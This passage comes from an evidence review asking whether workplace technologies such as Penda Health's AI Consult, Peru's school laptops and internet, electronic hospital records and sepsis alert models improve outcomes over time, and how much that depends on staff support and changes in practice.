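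Penda was also improving the program during the first month. It had become too slow in busy clinics to give advice in time, so engineers rewrote it to respond in under three seconds on average. The team changed the alerts so they no longer recommended tests that Penda's clinics could not do. The red alerts were not reliably visible in the early weeks, so a clinician who did not act on a warning in February may have been unconvinced by it or may never have seen it.

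So the comparison between clinicians with and without the program is randomised, but the comparison between training and active deployment is before-and-after, and has the same weakness as the hospital studies. In March, clinicians had a better program, more practice with it and more support, all at once. Penda could have separated the effect of support from the other two by coaching only half of the clinicians who had the program.

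Penda also did not coach any clinicians who lacked the program. Some of what the coaches taught, such as writing notes during the visit, might have improved care without AI. Penda could have tested this easily, because the silent version already let it measure how many visits those clinicians left in red.

OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse and report it, and selected the doctors who rated the notes. The raters saw only the clinicians' notes, and AI Consult encourages longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the record rather than in the care. This matters most for history-taking, where a question the clinician asked but did not write down would look like an omission.

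Active deployment did not work for every clinician. The tenth of clinicians who ignored the most alerts had improved early on but slipped back towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had lost interest. Taking the advice seriously also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the program and 13.0 minutes without it. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, the difference would come to nearly 23,000 hours of clinicians' time, which a buyer looking only at the price of the software would miss.

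### Penda Health: the randomised trial

Four days after the first study ended, Penda's clinics began a larger trial to test whether the program improved patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the program but had no part in running the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

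Agweyu and colleagues wanted to test the program in ordinary conditions, so they added no incentives or enforcement to make clinicians use it. It still ran automatically, and clinicians could take or ignore its advice. Penda already gave its clinicians regular audits, peer review and performance feedback, so both groups had some support.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. It happened to 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the program and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a likely range of 0.55 to 1.08, so the difference was not statistically significant.

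The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the program, but the odds ratio was below 1, which means fewer failures with the program. The two groups were treated in different mixes of clinics, and failure rates can differ between clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, saw 23% of the patients in the program group and 9% of those in the other group. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the program, though the true effect could be anything from 13 fewer to one more.

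Clinicians with the program kept better records. A panel of family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and rated these clinicians higher on diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times as high for each. But the program made no clear difference to specific decisions, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics or whether people with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment. Some of these patient groups were small, but if the better plans reflected much better care, there should have been some sign of it in these decisions.

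Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinician's decision about how much of the advice to follow was unjustified in 72% of cases.

The lack of extra coaching and recognition could explain the disappointing result, and the figures on unused advice make that explanation reasonable, but they do not prove it. The earlier study included coaching for more than half of its length, and its patients were not clearly better off either. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the program said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients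 answered the calls, which further weakens the comparison.

Another possibility is that the program improves decisions that rarely matter within two weeks. Most of Penda's patients are young, many have infections that clear up by themselves, and 98% avoided treatment failure without the program. Better control of blood pressure would take years to prevent a stroke. Clinicians may also have learned from the program in the first study and applied those lessons in the trial. In that study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the program. If some of them were then in the trial group without it, they may have made fewer mistakes than clinicians who had never used it.

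The trial was also too small to settle the matter. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was ambitious for a program that only offers advice. If the true effect is the one they estimated, a trial would need about 40,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting it, roughly four times as many as they enrolled. Simulations suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect an effect on hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer.

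The AI program is cheap enough that even a small benefit is worth looking for. It cost about $0.04 per patient, and clinicians who had it spent about $0.15 less per patient on antibiotics. That saving excludes the cost of building and maintaining the program and of coaching clinicians to use it. Coaching could easily cost more than the AI if it proved essential, and nobody has yet measured what it adds to patients' health.

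Penda has enough patients to test whether coaching makes a difference. About 185,000 visits a year would meet the conditions of its first study if patients consented at the same rate. A trial that coached half the clinicians in each group could show within a few months whether coaching changes how they respond to the alerts. Detecting an effect on patient outcomes would take much longer.

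## Do results come with time?

Patients in Penda's trial had 14 days to benefit from the AI program, and pupils in Pakistan had their screens or tablets for at most four months. Anyone who expects a J-curve can object that these trials ended too soon. A few school programmes and hospital systems have run long enough to test that objection.

### Laptops in Peru

One Laptop per Child, a project from the MIT Media Lab, offered governments a cheap, sturdy laptop for children in poor countries. Peru bought 902,000 of them, more than any other country. In *Technology and Child Development*, Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues (2017) found no effect on mathematics or language test scores after 15 months.

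The gains might have come later, once teachers had learned to use the laptops. *Laptops in the long run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten years of records from another 531 rural primary schools, 296 of which had been randomly assigned to the programme. By the end of 2009, almost every pupil in the programme schools had a laptop, which came with 39 applications and about 200 e-books but no internet connection.

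The main measure was the national examination that second graders took every year from 2009 to 2016. No group of second graders had used the laptops for more than about two years, so rising scores would have meant the schools were getting better at using them. Scores did not rise steadily relative to the comparison schools. Across all eight years, the researchers could rule out average gains above 0.05 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in reading. They also followed individual pupils and found no gains in secondary school examinations or university enrolment.

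The published article is more cautious about harm than the earlier working paper. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), the working paper, stated in its summary that pupils with laptops were less likely to finish primary and secondary school on time. The estimated falls were 2.2 and 3.1 percentage points, but neither was statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. *Do Children Benefit from Personal Laptops in the Long Run?* (Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief, repeated both figures without that warning. The published article's summary reports no significant effect on completing either stage.

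It still reports "some evidence" that fewer pupils moved up a grade each year. The working paper estimated the fall at 1 percentage point, and VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), an article by the researchers, describes this result as barely significant at the 10% level after a similar adjustment. The laptops did not help much, though they probably did little harm.

Teachers in the programme were supposed to attend a 40-hour course on operating the laptops and teaching with them. In a 2013 survey of 140 of the schools, about 63% of teachers in programme schools said they had received training, compared with 28% in comparison schools. But teachers in programme schools were not significantly better at using the laptops, other computers or the internet. They reported about 4.5 hours of computer use in class each week, against 3.7 hours in comparison schools. IT specialists visited programme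 schools slightly more often, mostly for repairs and maintenance. Pupils became much better at operating the laptops, and used them more for entertainment, but their reasoning and memory did not clearly improve.

Cueto and colleagues conclude that teachers needed more help with teaching. That may be right, but no group of schools got better help, so the trial did not test it. The results could also mean that the laptops were a poor way to teach second graders, however well teachers were trained.

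The trial also gives its weakest evidence for the later years, when a delayed benefit would be expected to appear. The government began giving some laptops to the comparison schools in 2011, and by 2019 they had 0.4 per pupil. The programme schools had fewer working laptops from 2014 on because some broke or went missing. The later results therefore compare having a laptop for almost every child with having a few shared ones. Fewer schools also held the examination, 39% in 2016 compared with at least 59% up to 2013. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the findings hold for the earlier years, when the difference in access was larger. This is reassuring about the average effect, but results from the early years cannot show whether benefits appeared later.

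### Internet access in the same country

Peru's schools also provide the best evidence that results can grow. Lakdawala, Nakasone and Kho (2023), in *Dynamic Impacts of School-Based Internet Access on Student Learning*, studied a national programme that connected public primary schools to the internet over many years. They found that scores on the same second-grade examination rose slightly at first and then kept rising for later groups of pupils.

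The 2021 version of the study, by Kho, Lakdawala and Nakasone, covers 23,318 schools and about 2.3 million pupils. Schools got internet access in different years, so the researchers could compare each school's scores before and after it got access, and allow for changes over the same years at unconnected schools of similar size.

| Time since connection | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.028 SD | 0.018 SD |
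| Fifth year | 0.111 SD | 0.063 SD |
| Sixth year and later | 0.143 SD | 0.078 SD |

The fifth-year gain in mathematics would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. A study that stopped after one year would have found almost no gain, and with a few hundred schools it could not have distinguished that gain from chance.

If the laptops had followed the same path as the internet connections from 2009 to 2016, their average effect would have been roughly 0.08 SD in mathematics and 0.05 SD in reading. The laptop trial rules out both effects, so the laptops did worse than the connections, and a lack of time cannot explain the difference.

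Kho and colleagues think the schools needed time to hire people who could use the internet connection. After going online, schools became more likely to have a teacher with computer training. The study puts the increase at 30% after five years in one passage and 57% after four in another. This is the complementary investment that the economists' theory predicts. But most of the hiring happened in the first two years, and scores kept rising for at least four more. Teachers may have needed those extra years to learn from their new colleagues, or the hiring may have mattered less than the researchers suggest. The researchers acknowledge they cannot measure how much the connection and the teachers increased each other's effect, because schools chose whom to hire.

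Another possible explanation is that the internet improved. A laptop with 200 e-books has the same e-books five years later, while a school that went online in 2008 had far more lesson plans and videos to choose from by 2013 without doing anything. If this were the reason, schools that connected late should have gained more from the start. Kho and colleagues found no significant difference between early and late adopters, which is some evidence against this explanation.

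The size of the mathematics gain is also less certain than the table suggests. Before schools went online, their mathematics scores were already improving by an estimated 0.008 SD a year relative to other schools, though this could have been chance. If that trend was real and continued, it would account for 0.04 to 0.05 SD of the fifth-year gain of 0.111 SD. The reading estimates show no such trend. Growth after connection also remained when the researchers allowed trends to differ by district and earlier performance.

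Internet access at home did not have the same effect. *Do Children Benefit from Internet Access?* reports a trial in Peru that randomly gave some children laptops with high-speed internet, some laptops alone, and some neither. The children with internet access became better at using it but did not improve significantly in mathematics or reading. The trial measured results after only nine months, so it cannot show whether the gains at school came from teachers or from the extra years.

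### Two American school programmes

Cognitive Tutor Algebra I combines a textbook and classroom lessons with software that adapts to each pupil's answers. Its makers recommend three days of lessons and two days on the computer each week. Between 2007 and 2013 the US Department of Education paid the RAND Corporation to test the course in 147 schools in seven states. Half of the schools, chosen at random, used it for two years, with a new group of pupils each year.

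According to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, first-year scores did not differ significantly between schools with the course and schools without it. In the second year, high school pupils scored about 0.2 SD higher in schools with the course. The estimate for middle schools was similar but not significant. Teachers got four days of training, and the researchers gave schools no more help than ordinary customers would get.

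A year without a significant gain followed by a year with one does not prove that the effect grew, because both estimates are uncertain, though the pattern would also fit teachers needing a year to adjust. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026), a federal review of the trial, gives the high school study its top rating for design but lists neither year's result as statistically significant.

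Surprisingly, pupils used the software less in the second year. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018) examined the software's records from 18 of the high schools that used the course. In the second year, the median pupil spent 24 hours on the software, down from 33, and worked 228 problems, down from 309. Pupils also departed further from the intended design, in which they move on only after mastering a topic. Teachers more often moved them ahead early, and several schools asked for the topics in a different order.

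If more use and higher fidelity produced better results, the second year should have been worse. Teachers may have learned which parts of the software were worth the time, or their classroom lessons, which took up most of the week, may have improved. Israni and colleagues raise the first possibility, but estimate that moving pupils ahead early lowered their results by about 0.15 SD. That estimate could largely reflect differences between pupils, since teachers mostly seem to have moved those who were falling behind. A buyer who had tracked only hours of use would have concluded that the second year was going badly.

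The delay lasted longer in Mooresville, a small North Carolina school district that became a national model for giving pupils laptops. In *One-To-One Technology and Student Outcomes* (2017), Marie Hull and Katherine Duch compared changes in its test scores with changes in other districts. They found no significant gains at first but an improvement in mathematics of about 0.13 standard deviations after several years. Hull told The Hechinger Report, in *Putting an ed tech darling in context*, that the delay matched accounts of teachers who at first resisted the laptops and needed time for training.

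Besides buying laptops, the district trained teachers extensively, offered online courses and rearranged its budget to pay for them, according to the Christensen Institute's *Moorseville Graded School District* (2015). One of the district's directors stressed that measurable results still took several years. Because the laptops and the other changes came together, the study cannot show which of them mattered. The effects of any other reforms in Mooresville during those years would also be attributed to the laptops. Mooresville was famous for its success, so its case offers little evidence about districts that tried the same thing and gave up.

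### American hospitals and their records

In 2009 Congress offered hospitals and doctors subsidies to adopt electronic patient records, with lower payments later for those that did not. According to the federal office that coordinates health IT, the share of general hospitals with at least a basic system rose from 9% in 2008 to 84% in 2015.

David Dranove, Chris Forman and colleagues (2014), in *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum*, studied 1996 to 2009, before the subsidies took effect. On average, hospitals' costs rose after they adopted electronic records. In places with many businesses that relied on IT, costs had fallen by about 3% within three years, but elsewhere they were still higher after six years.

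Both groups had time, so time alone cannot explain why only one of them saved money. The difference seems to have been whether a hospital could find people nearby who could install and adapt software. Early electric factories faced a similar shortage of architects and engineers. Hospitals have less choice over their location than over their training budget, so good management is less likely to explain the result. But places with a strong IT industry differ in other ways that affect costs, such as wages and competition between hospitals.

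Sunny Lin, Ashish Jha and Julia Adler-Milstein (2018) compared hospitals' electronic records with deaths among older patients within 30 days of admission, from 2008 to 2013. They counted how many functions each hospital's system had, such as ordering drugs or viewing test results. Their main result is the title of their article, *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality After Systems Have Had Time To Mature*.

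At the start, each additional function was associated with a death rate 0.11 percentage points higher. Death rates then fell by 0.09 percentage points a year for each function a hospital already had, and by 0.21 points a year for each one it added. These figures follow a J-curve.

These gains are probably too large to come entirely from the software. A hospital that added five functions would expect about one fewer death per 100 patients every year, which is a very large effect for better record-keeping. Hospitals that were adding functions were probably also improving in other ways, for example by hiring staff or tightening infection control. The subsidies pushed reluctant hospitals to buy the software too, but each hospital still decided how fast to add functions. Small and non-teaching hospitals gained the most, which would be surprising if technical skill were the main bottleneck. They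 may have had more room to improve.

### England and the veterans' hospitals

England's National Programme for IT ran for nine years and failed, which appears to be strong evidence against waiting for results. In 2011 the National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, concluded that the £2.7 billion spent so far on detailed care records had not been value for money. Its 2013 review reported that the health department estimated the whole programme's benefits up to March 2012 at £3.7 billion, about half of what it had cost by then. The department still forecast that the programme would eventually bring £10.7 billion in benefits against £9.8 billion in costs, with about two-thirds of those benefits yet to come.

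England's National Programme for IT gives little evidence of whether electronic hospital records bring results with time, because most of the hospitals never got the planned system. Lorenzo, the software meant for much of the country, was years late, so most of the programme's nine years went on contracts and development rather than on staff learning to use the system. Other parts of the programme did arrive, and by the end of 2007 every acute hospital in England could store and view X-rays digitally. The X-ray system already existed, and it replaced film without requiring doctors to change how they recorded everything else.

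The US Department of Veterans Affairs got further, and its experience is harder to excuse. Its clinicians and programmers began building their own records system in the late 1970s. In 2018 the department agreed to replace it with a commercial one from Cerner, now part of Oracle, under a contract worth up to $10 billion. The first hospital, in Spokane, Washington, switched in October 2020.

The department's inspector general reported in 2022 that the new system had sent more than 11,000 orders for care to a queue that clinicians did not know about. The department's own review found that this had harmed nearly 150 patients. After five hospitals had switched, the department stopped further launches in April 2023 to fix the problems, except at a hospital near Chicago that it shares with the military. In a September 2024 survey reported by the Government Accountability Office, 13% of users thought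 the new system made the department as efficient as possible, and 58% thought it increased risks to patients.

Nearly four years after the first launch, most users still had not accepted the new system. Part of the reason may be that the old system had four decades of complementary investment behind it. Staff had adapted their work to the system and the system to their work, and much of that investment was lost in the switch. A buyer replacing a mature system should expect a deeper dip than one replacing paper.

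The department planned to resume in 2026, starting with four Michigan hospitals in April, and to finish as early as 2031. If it used the pause well, those hospitals should have fewer lost orders and less disruption at launch than Spokane did. The department will have fixed less than it hoped if they start as badly as Spokane and improve as slowly.

### Time, or what people did with it

| Case | What happened over time | What else changed |
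|---|---|---|
| Laptops in Peru | No gain in eight years | A short course for some teachers, little help with teaching |
| Internet in Peru | Small gain in the first year, about four times as large by the fifth | Schools hired more computer-trained teachers |
| Cognitive Tutor | No clear gain in year one, about 0.2 SD in high schools in year two | Schools rearranged the course and used the software less |
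| Mooresville | Gain in mathematics after several years | Extensive training, new materials, a new budget |
| US hospitals, costs | Lower within three years in some places, still higher after six in others | Skilled IT workers were easier to find in some places |
| US hospitals, deaths | Fell as systems matured | Hospitals added functions and probably improved in other ways |
| England's hospital records | Most hospitals never got the full system | The software was late |
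| US veterans' hospitals | Most users still unhappy after almost four years | A long pause for repairs |

Time alone is not enough. Results did not improve over six to eight years with the laptops in Peru or in the hospitals in places with little IT. Where results did improve, people had usually hired or trained staff or rearranged the work. No case in the table clearly shows an institution that bought a technology, changed nothing else and got better results later.

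The changes may not have caused the improvement. In most of the cases that improved, institutions chose how much to change, and they may have changed more when things were already going well. A school whose pupils were learning from the internet had more reason to hire a computer teacher than one whose connection kept failing. The only long trial with random assignment is the laptop trial, where both the support and the results were poor. The tools also differed, since internet access gave teachers new material every year, while the laptops offered mostly games, basic applications and a fixed set of books.

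Selection can produce a J-curve even when no one learns anything. Suppose 100 hospitals buy the same system. It suits 50 of them, cutting their costs by 4%, and raises costs by 4% at the other 50. No hospital gets better at using it, but each year a fifth of those where it raises costs give it up, so the average saving among the remaining users grows.

1. In the first year, all 100 hospitals use the system and the average effect on costs is zero.
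2. After five years, all 50 hospitals that it suits are still using it, along with about 16 of the others.
3. The average hospital still using the system now saves about 2%, and a researcher who looks only at current users sees a benefit that grew with experience.

Studies of whether results improve with time should count every institution that ever bought the technology, including those that dropped it. Kho and colleagues did this. About 29% of Peru's public primary schools reported losing their internet connection, and fewer than half of those got it back. The researchers still counted them all as connected, which if anything makes the gains look smaller. The laptop trial also compared all the schools originally assigned to each group, whether or not their laptops still worked.

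Even so, some schools dropped out of the internet study's data, mostly because they had too few second graders to take the exam. When the researchers kept only schools with results for every year, the estimated growth was about the same size but no longer statistically significant. Staff surveys are more vulnerable to this kind of dropout. If the nurses who most dislike the new system leave the veterans' hospitals, average satisfaction will rise even if the system never changes.

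If customers who have used a provider's product for five years report good results, this kind of selection may be the only reason. A buyer can ask the provider how many customers bought the product five years ago and what happened to those who left.

To separate the effect of time from the effect of continued effort, a trial would have to vary the effort after the launch and then wait. Peru was close to being able to run one. By 2011 it had nearly 300 randomly chosen schools with a laptop for almost every child, 235 comparison schools and a national examination every year, but it began giving laptops to the comparison schools. If it had instead sent coaches to a random half of the schools that already had laptops, the examinations up to 2016 could have shown whether the teachers needed more time or more help.

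## Can a better tool do without changes in practice?

Coaches for Peru's teachers would have cost money every year. Many buyers hope instead for a tool so good that staff can keep their old routines. Hospitals have tried software that warns staff when a patient is getting worse, and schools have tried programs that teach each pupil at the right level and require little work from the teacher.

### Epic's sepsis model

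In 2018, Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic patient records, released a model that predicts sepsis. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a risk score for each patient from the hospital's records. More than half of American hospitals have used it, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model had an AUC of 0.63. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. At the alert level the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

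Doctors were already treating many of the patients the model did flag. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it picked out only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. Per 1,000 stays, a hospital would have had to check 181 flagged patients to find about five whose treatment was late. Better training might have persuaded nurses to check all 181, but they would still have found only about five.

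The model's design may explain part of this. It used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, so a doctor who already suspected the illness could raise the patient's score by ordering them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, reports that the model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time overall. This fell to 63% using only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% using only data from before they ordered a blood culture. Staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

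Epic had reported much better results. One of the researchers who tested the model said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, which he considered imprecise, though he said its analysis was not wrong. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) lists outside tests with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, the hospitals that most need a warning.

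Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's own tests of the new version had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the company's figures were about right.

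Most alerts were still wrong. When Wong and colleagues set the new model to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. The 60% also overstates how many cases the model caught at Michigan, because the researchers left out about 30% of the sepsis patients there. Those patients met the criteria within their first hour, before a blood count was available, and the model needs one to give reliable scores in that hour. If they are included, the model caught about 42%.

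All four health systems kept the same workflow and changed only the model that triggered the alerts, as many buyers would like to do. But Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure whether fewer patients died. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### TREWS and Kaiser's remote nurses

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which also looks for sepsis. Its alerts go to the doctors and nurses treating the patient. A doctor then has to confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until there is more information. The doctor can order treatment from the same page.

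Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, report two years of results from five hospitals using TREWS, a sepsis alert system. TREWS detected 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts, 73% of them within three hours, whereas staff respond to 6% to 45% of alerts from most systems of this kind. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the cases they evaluated, but this is not an independent measure of accuracy, because the alert may have influenced the doctor's diagnosis.

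TREWS came with a great deal of support. Before launching it at the hospital that Henry and colleagues studied, the developers recruited respected clinicians to promote it and met staff to explain how they had tested it and discuss how it would fit into clinical work. They ran it for about four months in the emergency department only before extending it to the wards. They also delayed each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ failure, because clinicians wanted to be able to check the warning at the bedside. The delay gave up some of the early warning so that staff would believe the alert.

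The researchers interviewed 20 of the hospital's clinicians. None fully understood how TREWS reached its conclusions, and few thought they needed to. They trusted it because colleagues recommended it and they had seen it be right. But they had all used it for at least six months and agreed to talk about it, so they may have been more enthusiastic than most.

The main evidence that TREWS saves lives comes from a 2022 study of 6,877 patients with sepsis, by Adams and colleagues. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review from August 2026, summarises the results. After adjusting for differences between patients, death rates were 3.3 percentage points lower (likely range 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

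That study compared quick responses with slow ones, not hospitals that had TREWS with hospitals that didn't. Response speed was not randomly assigned, and a doctor on a well-staffed shift may both confirm alerts sooner and give better care in other ways. The result is therefore stronger evidence that acting quickly matters than that TREWS itself reduces deaths. Some of the people who built the system also evaluated it, and their listed affiliations include a company, Bayesian Health.

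Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which owns 21 hospitals, uses a tool called Advance Alert Monitor to predict whether a ward patient will die or need an unplanned move to intensive care. The tool issues an alert when the risk over the next 12 hours reaches 8%, about once a day for every 35 patients. In two pilot hospitals, clinicians could see the risk scores on their own screens. According to *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done* (2020), Kaiser removed the scores from those screens before expanding to the other 19 hospitals, and had specially trained nurses watch the alerts remotely.

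These are the steps after an alert:

1. A remote nurse reviews the patient's chart and, if the danger looks real, calls the rapid-response nurse at the hospital.
2. The rapid-response nurse assesses the patient and contacts the doctor, all within three hours.
3. The doctor may move the patient to intensive care, change the treatment or call in palliative care specialists, who help seriously ill patients decide what treatment they want.
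4. The remote nurse checks that all this has happened.

Rapid-response nurses have no regular patients of their own. Kaiser needed the equivalent of 4.2 full-time rapid-response nurses per hospital, according to *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile by the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. That is enough to keep one on duty day and night if each works 40 hours a week. Across 21 hospitals, that is about 88 nurses, in addition to those working remotely. Nurses followed the procedure more than 90% of the time.

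*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) compared patients who reached the alert level after the program started at their hospital with similar patients at hospitals that did not have it yet. Patients at hospitals with the program were 16% less likely to die within 30 days (likely range 10% to 22%), a difference that AHRQ puts at 3.8 percentage points. About 80 in every 1,000 ward patients reached the alert level, which amounts to about three deaths avoided per 1,000 ward patients.

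This is better evidence than the three children's hospitals provide about computerised orders, because 19 hospitals adopted the program at different times and the analysis allowed for trends over time. But only the first three started in random order, and Kaiser chose the order of the rest for practical reasons. The study also cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the nurses. A nurse who is free to look for patients in trouble might save lives without any software.

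| System | Accuracy | Who received the alert | What they had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model | Caught 33% of sepsis cases; 12% of flagged patients had sepsis | Clinicians | Depended on the hospital | Outcomes not measured in the 2021 study |
| TREWS | Caught 82% of sepsis cases; clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated | Doctors and nurses treating the patient | Confirm, dismiss or pause the alert, then order treatment | Death rate 3.3 points lower when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours |
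| Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor | Caught 49% of patients who got worse; AUC 0.82 | Remote nurses | Review the chart, then call a nurse who had to assess the patient within three hours | 16% lower risk of death within 30 days |

The accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because the studies defined sepsis differently and Kaiser's model predicts something else. Even so, Kaiser's program seems to have prevented deaths although its model missed half of the patients it was supposed to catch. The October 2026 commentary attributes much of the difference between Epic's model and TREWS to the fact that nurses and doctors helped design TREWS. That is plausible, but the two systems also differed in their data, their definitions and the support they had from the hospitals, as the commentary acknowledges.

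All three were still in use in recent years. Use of TREWS has stayed high across the five hospitals. AHRQ reported in 2023 that Kaiser's program was running in all 21 of its hospitals and that several other organisations had asked about copying it.

### How accuracy and response limit each other

Suppose 70 of a hospital's 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Without a warning, doctors would treat 35 of them in time and 35 too late. The hospital installs software that flags 60% of patients who have sepsis (its sensitivity) and 12% of those who do not (its false-alarm rate). Staff act on 40% of the alerts.

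1. The software flags 42 of the 70 patients with sepsis and misses 28.
2. It also flags 112 of the 930 patients without sepsis, so only 27% of its 154 alerts are right.
3. Staff act on about 61 alerts, of which about 17 are for patients with sepsis.
4. Half of those 17 would have had prompt treatment anyway. The software gets about eight patients treated sooner.

The number of patients who benefit is *L* × *s* × *a*, where *L* is the number of patients whom doctors would otherwise treat late, *s* is the software's sensitivity and *a* is the share of alerts that staff act on. The table shows how this number changes when the hospital improves the software, the staff response or both.

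| | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Share of alerts acted on | Alerts acted on | Patients treated sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 12% | 40% | 61 | 8 |
| More accurate software | 80% | 6% | 40% | 45 | 11 |
| Better response | 60% | 12% | 90% | 138 | 19 |
| Both | 80% | 6% | 90% | 101 | 25 |
| Perfect software, same response | 100% | 0% | 40% | 28 | 14 |

Perfect software with the same staff response would help fewer patients than the original software with a better response. But even if staff acted on every original alert, they could help at most 21 of the 35 patients, because the software never flags the other 14. At Michigan, acting on every alert from Epic's first model could have helped at most about five patients per 1,000 stays.

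The last row is too pessimistic, because nurses who learned that every alert was right would probably act on more than 40% of them. If they acted on 54%, perfect software would match the better response. Greater accuracy can therefore replace some training. The formula leaves out false alarms, but they affect how much work staff do for each useful alert, and so how long staff will keep responding. Ignoring alerts loses less of the benefit if the ignored alerts are mostly false.

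*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only three of 11 studies of sepsis alerts looked at what the alerts changed in practice or for patients. One was a Thai trial that randomly assigned groups of patients. With the alerts, 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% without them.

The strongest evidence for a warning system comes from a newer trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use one or not. The software looked for danger signs in what nurses wrote in patients' records. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in the units that had it and 0.95% in the others. That difference amounts to one death avoided for every 250 patients, a large effect for a warning. The trial can't show how much the units' response contributed, but it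 makes it hard to argue that such tools never help.

### Mindspark, in and out of school

Mindspark, the adaptive program that Muralidharan and Singh fitted into school timetables, is made by the Indian company Educational Initiatives. Muralidharan and colleagues had earlier studied it in after-school centres in Delhi that did not involve the pupils' regular teachers. Pupils could attend for 90 minutes a day, six days a week, and spent half of each session on the software and half with a teaching assistant in a group of 12 to 15.

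Over four and a half months, pupils offered a place gained 0.37 SD more in mathematics and 0.23 SD more in Hindi than those who were not. The centres bypassed schoolteachers but still used teaching assistants, and the trial did not separate the software's effect from theirs. The trial was also small, with 314 pupils offered places, and all the families had chosen to apply. The centres cost $180 per pupil a year.

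The test inside government schools was harder because the software had to replace lessons instead of adding to them. Replacing lessons has often gone badly. Muralidharan and Singh cite two programmes in India that lowered scores when computers replaced ordinary teaching, and a large trial of Khan Academy in Brazil that found no significant gain. In Rajasthan they randomly chose 40 of 80 schools for Mindspark, reaching about 6,500 pupils in grades one to eight.

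Each class had six periods a week in a computer lab, which replaced between a quarter and half of its ordinary mathematics and Hindi lessons. Pupils shared laptops when there were too few. They learned from the software, while the teacher was supposed to keep order and answer questions, although observers found teachers in the lab only about half the time. Each school also had a lab assistant, hired locally for about $150 a month, who kept the machines running and helped pupils log in but did not teach.

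After 18 months, pupils in the Mindspark schools were ahead of comparison pupils by 0.22 SD in mathematics and 0.20 SD in Hindi. The comparison pupils had gained 0.47 SD and 0.31 SD, so Mindspark increased the gains by roughly half in mathematics and two-thirds in Hindi. Some schools had also given the two subjects more time, but schools that kept the total time the same as in the comparison school had nearly identical gains. The programme cost about $39 per pupil a year.

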